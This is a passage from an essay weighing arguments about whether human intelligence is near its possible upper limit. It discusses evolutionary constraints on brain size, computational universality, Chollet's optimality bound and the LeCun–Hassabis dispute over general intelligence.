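Machines aren't limited by food supply or skull size either. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 67 million brains at 15 watts each. Korteling and colleagues conclude that no law of physics prevents a machine from having much greater computing power than a brain. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much more intelligent such a machine would be. Laughlin expects diminishing returns in brains, not a hard limit, and the measurements from games and language models show that machines can have diminishing returns too.

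### Why evolution stopped where it did

Someone who thinks people are near a ceiling can also appeal to natural selection. If greater intelligence had been useful and possible, our lineage should have kept getting cleverer. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth adds that the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals. When separate lineages evolve the same design, there may be little left to improve.

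But selection stops when the drawbacks of a change outweigh its benefits, which can happen far below the best possible design. Suppose each doubling of brain size brings an animal the same benefit, while the effort of feeding the brain rises in proportion to its size. The best size is then inversely proportional to the effort needed to get a given amount of food. If that effort halves, the best size doubles, although extra brain tissue is no more useful than before.

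Some evidence suggests that food limited brain size. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023) argues that brain size depends on how much energy an animal can reliably supply, because it can't cut its brain's energy use during a famine. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, use about 9% of their calories on them, and may have to look for food for eight hours a day. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that cooking, which gets more calories out of the same food, freed our ancestors from this limit about 1.5 million years ago. Around then, their brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 60 billion. Modern humans have 86 billion. The timing fits her explanation, but it would also fit if larger brains came first and allowed our ancestors to learn to cook.

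A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, but Hofman doubts that this sets the limit on brain size, because much of a primate's brain can grow after birth. More growth after birth means a longer childhood and slower reproduction. Genes that improve thinking may also do harm. *Genomic trade-offs* (2018) suggests that some of the variants behind human intelligence also cause autism and schizophrenia, and compares them with the gene variant that protects people from malaria if they inherit one copy but causes sickle cell disease if they inherit two.

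Evolution might have stopped at our level of intelligence because a more capable brain would have needed more food and a longer childhood, but a machine needs neither. So even if human intelligence was the best compromise for a hunter-gatherer, that is only weak evidence that it is close to the best possible. Only diminishing returns to thinking itself would also limit machines, and the biological record doesn't show whether evolution stopped for that reason or because of the demands of food and childhood.

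An opposing evolutionary argument is that people are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build a civilisation, like the first amphibian that could just manage to crawl onto a beach. A commenter who argues this on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion started by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, reasons that people have had much the same brains for at least 3,000 years, and probably 20,000. On an evolutionary timescale, the commenter says, they built civilisation almost as soon as the cleverest of them could, while earlier hominids, only slightly less intelligent, never did in millions of years.

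Here "almost" has to cover hundreds of thousands of years, because that is how long our species existed before anyone farmed. The right climate, a large enough population or accumulated knowledge may have been missing, as well as ability. Even if the commenter is right, the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation doesn't tell us the maximum possible. But it would be a coincidence if the two were equal, so the argument does shift the burden of proof onto those who think they are.

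Korteling and colleagues suggest that how close people are to the optimum depends on the ability. Evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is probably less than 100,000 years old, or about 4,000 generations. If so, people should be much closer to the optimum at catching a ball than at algebra. This fits the evidence that people combine sight and touch almost perfectly but are slow and unreliable at long multiplication.

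### Is there a higher kind of mind?

According to the universality argument, machines may think faster than people and remember more, but they could not be a higher *kind* of mind. The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of a view like this. The argument draws on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that one machine can carry out any computation, given the right program and unlimited time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the steps of such a program. If thinking is a kind of computation, that person could work through the thoughts of any possible mind, one step at a time. On this view, people differ in kind from chimpanzees because only people are universal in this sense, and nothing could be more universal than they are.

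The argument depends heavily on the words "unlimited time". Someone who did one step of a computation every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete 2.5 billion steps, which a phone can do in about a second. If a language model does 200 billion calculations for each token, producing one token by hand at that rate would take more than 6,000 years. Many people could share the work, but only for steps that don't depend on each other's results.

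Following a program also doesn't give a person the skill it contains. Someone who worked out a chess program's moves by hand would play superbly but might learn nothing about chess. Finding such a program is a different task from following it. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion mentions the common objection that an ant could also count as a universal computer. The reply there is that universal *learning* depends on a mind's software, and an ant doesn't have the right kind. This distinction is reasonable, but Turing's proof is about carrying out programs, so it doesn't support a claim about universal learning. Nobody has proved that people can discover or understand everything that a better learner could.

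Another commenter asks at what IQ universality begins. Plenty of people would probably never invent quantum mechanics, even with eternal youth and a laptop. If people differ in how close they come to universality, some other mind might come closer than any of them. If there is a sharp line instead, its defenders should be able to say roughly who is above it.

The claim is hard to test by looking for things that people can't understand. The NESS's *Peak Intelligence* (2019) considers whether physics might be beyond us as calculus is beyond a cat, and expects that science would then keep slowing down rather than stop suddenly. But science would also slow down if the remaining problems were longer but still within our understanding, so we couldn't easily tell which was the cause.

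Working memory, the amount a person can keep in mind at once, is a harder case. Defenders of universality say people can write things down. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, replies that a person with 500 variables in a notebook can still think about only seven or so at a time, and will miss patterns that involve all 500. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose seven variables from 500. Looking at each group for one second would take 47 million years, and some patterns wouldn't show up in any of the groups.

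Towell goes too far in calling such patterns invisible. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. Nobody can tell whether the lamp is on by looking at only seven of the switches, or even 499. Yet a child can work it out by going along the row and keeping track of whether the number of raised switches so far is odd or even. A small working memory is enough when someone has found a procedure that breaks the problem into small steps. But it makes the procedure harder to find, and some problems may not have a short one.

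A person may be unable to follow an answer today only because of the way it is written. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, which would take 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. The 76,000-line version would take less than three days. Nobody could follow the code at that speed, but the shorter version is much closer to something a person could hope to understand.

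Some defenders accept that differences of degree could be enormous. One participant in the LessWrong discussion expects that an AI could solve problems in a reasonable time that would take human scientists centuries, but doubts that it could solve any that people would *never* solve. That position is consistent and may be true, but it concerns what people could do with unlimited time, so it implies nothing about how they would rank against a machine in a year or a lifetime.

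### Chollet's upper bound

François Chollet thinks people are near a ceiling for a different reason. In a 2026 post, which Towell quotes, he rejects the idea of an AI with an IQ of 10,000 and describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". A mind converts experience into knowledge that it can apply to new situations. Chollet compares making it more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly round. He treats speed, memory and recall as separate advantages, which people can mostly get from tools.

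Such a bound exists for some problems. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 numbered boxes, and a player may ask only yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so no mind, however large, can average noticeably fewer than ten questions. A player can reach that limit by asking whether the number is above 500 and then continuing to halve the range.

The bound changes when the problems change. If the prize is in one of the first ten boxes 90% of the time, our player still needs about ten questions. Someone who first asks whether it is in the first ten, then keeps halving the range, needs only about five. But if the prize is equally likely to be anywhere, this second player needs about eleven. Each player is close to perfect in the setting where it beats the other.

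Towell makes this objection to Chollet in general terms, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. He accepts that people learn very efficiently from few examples, but thinks they do so on the kinds of problems their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool. He gives protein folding as an example of a different kind of problem, where thousands of parts affect each other at once. People and supercomputers worked on it for decades, but it remained unsolved until AlphaFold.

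AlphaFold is a mixed example because it learned from a huge collection of known protein structures. It shows that people are poor at predicting protein shapes, but not that they would learn less efficiently than AlphaFold from the same data. Chollet could also count AlphaFold as a tool that people built. But if tools include AI systems that do the thinking, we learn little about people from the claim that they can make up for their limits with tools.

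The evidence that people are near the bound is also weak. Towell supports Chollet with scores on ARC, Chollet's own puzzles, where people get about 85% and AI systems scored much lower. The best models have since nearly mastered the first two versions, but that doesn't refute Chollet, because they had far more training than any person, and his measure counts that against them. The third version gives no extra credit for using fewer moves than a person, so its scores can't show how far efficiency could exceed the human level.

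Even if Chollet is right about the conversion ratio, a machine with the same ratio as a person could learn in an hour what takes the person a year, provided it could gather the experience that quickly. People would then be near the limit of intelligence in his sense, but machines would still far surpass them at most jobs.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the tasks they have in mind

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. He argued that people are specialised and only seem general to themselves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that people are general in all the problems they can imagine, but that there are many others they can't imagine. He thinks people are terrible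 at chess, for example, because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he called brains "extremely general", because they are approximately Turing machines and could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He was also less troubled that people play chess imperfectly than impressed that they invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

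LeCun and three colleagues developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people.

The claim about a tiny fraction is easy to confirm. Hofman gives an estimate of 1.25 × 10^12 bytes, or 10^13 bits, for the brain's storage. It can take 2^n bits to write down a rule that determines whether a lamp is on for every setting of n switches. A brain of that capacity could store any such rule for 43 switches, but almost none for 44.

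But a computer with 1,000 times the memory would reach only 53 switches, so on this test it is hardly more general than a person. Nearly all of these rules are also patternless, and nobody would have a use for them. Counting every possible problem makes both people and any machine that anyone could build look specialised.

The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that machines beat people at chess, but they differ over which tasks count and how much time and memory to allow.

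| Who | Tasks that count | Time and memory allowed | View of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Anything a computer could learn | As much as the task needs | Extremely general |
| LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues | All problems, including ones people can't imagine | What people really have | Specialised |
| Chollet | Learning to handle new situations | Left out of the measure | Near the limit |

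"General" also has a more ordinary sense. Fast Company notes that many researchers call people generalists because they can do many different things, especially compared with a calculator, even if they aren't the best at all of them. This sense doesn't require a claim about every computable task, and people's limits at chess don't count against it.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace general intelligence as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the ability to learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast an AI learns. They expect specialised systems to do best, because an AI that spreads limited resources over many tasks has less for each. They doubt, for example, that the system that predicts how proteins fold should also do the laundry.

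That argument is persuasive when the tasks have little in common, but when they overlap, learning one can help with another, as the paper concedes. The Riemann proof drew on several distant fields of mathematics, and a system trained on only one of them might not have found it.

Their definition still needs a task suite. It leaves out useless tasks, which avoids the problem of the patternless rules, but they don't define usefulness. They say that economic value and social agreement are both possible standards. As with Chollet's measure, the weight given to each skill can then affect which of two AIs ranks as more adaptable.
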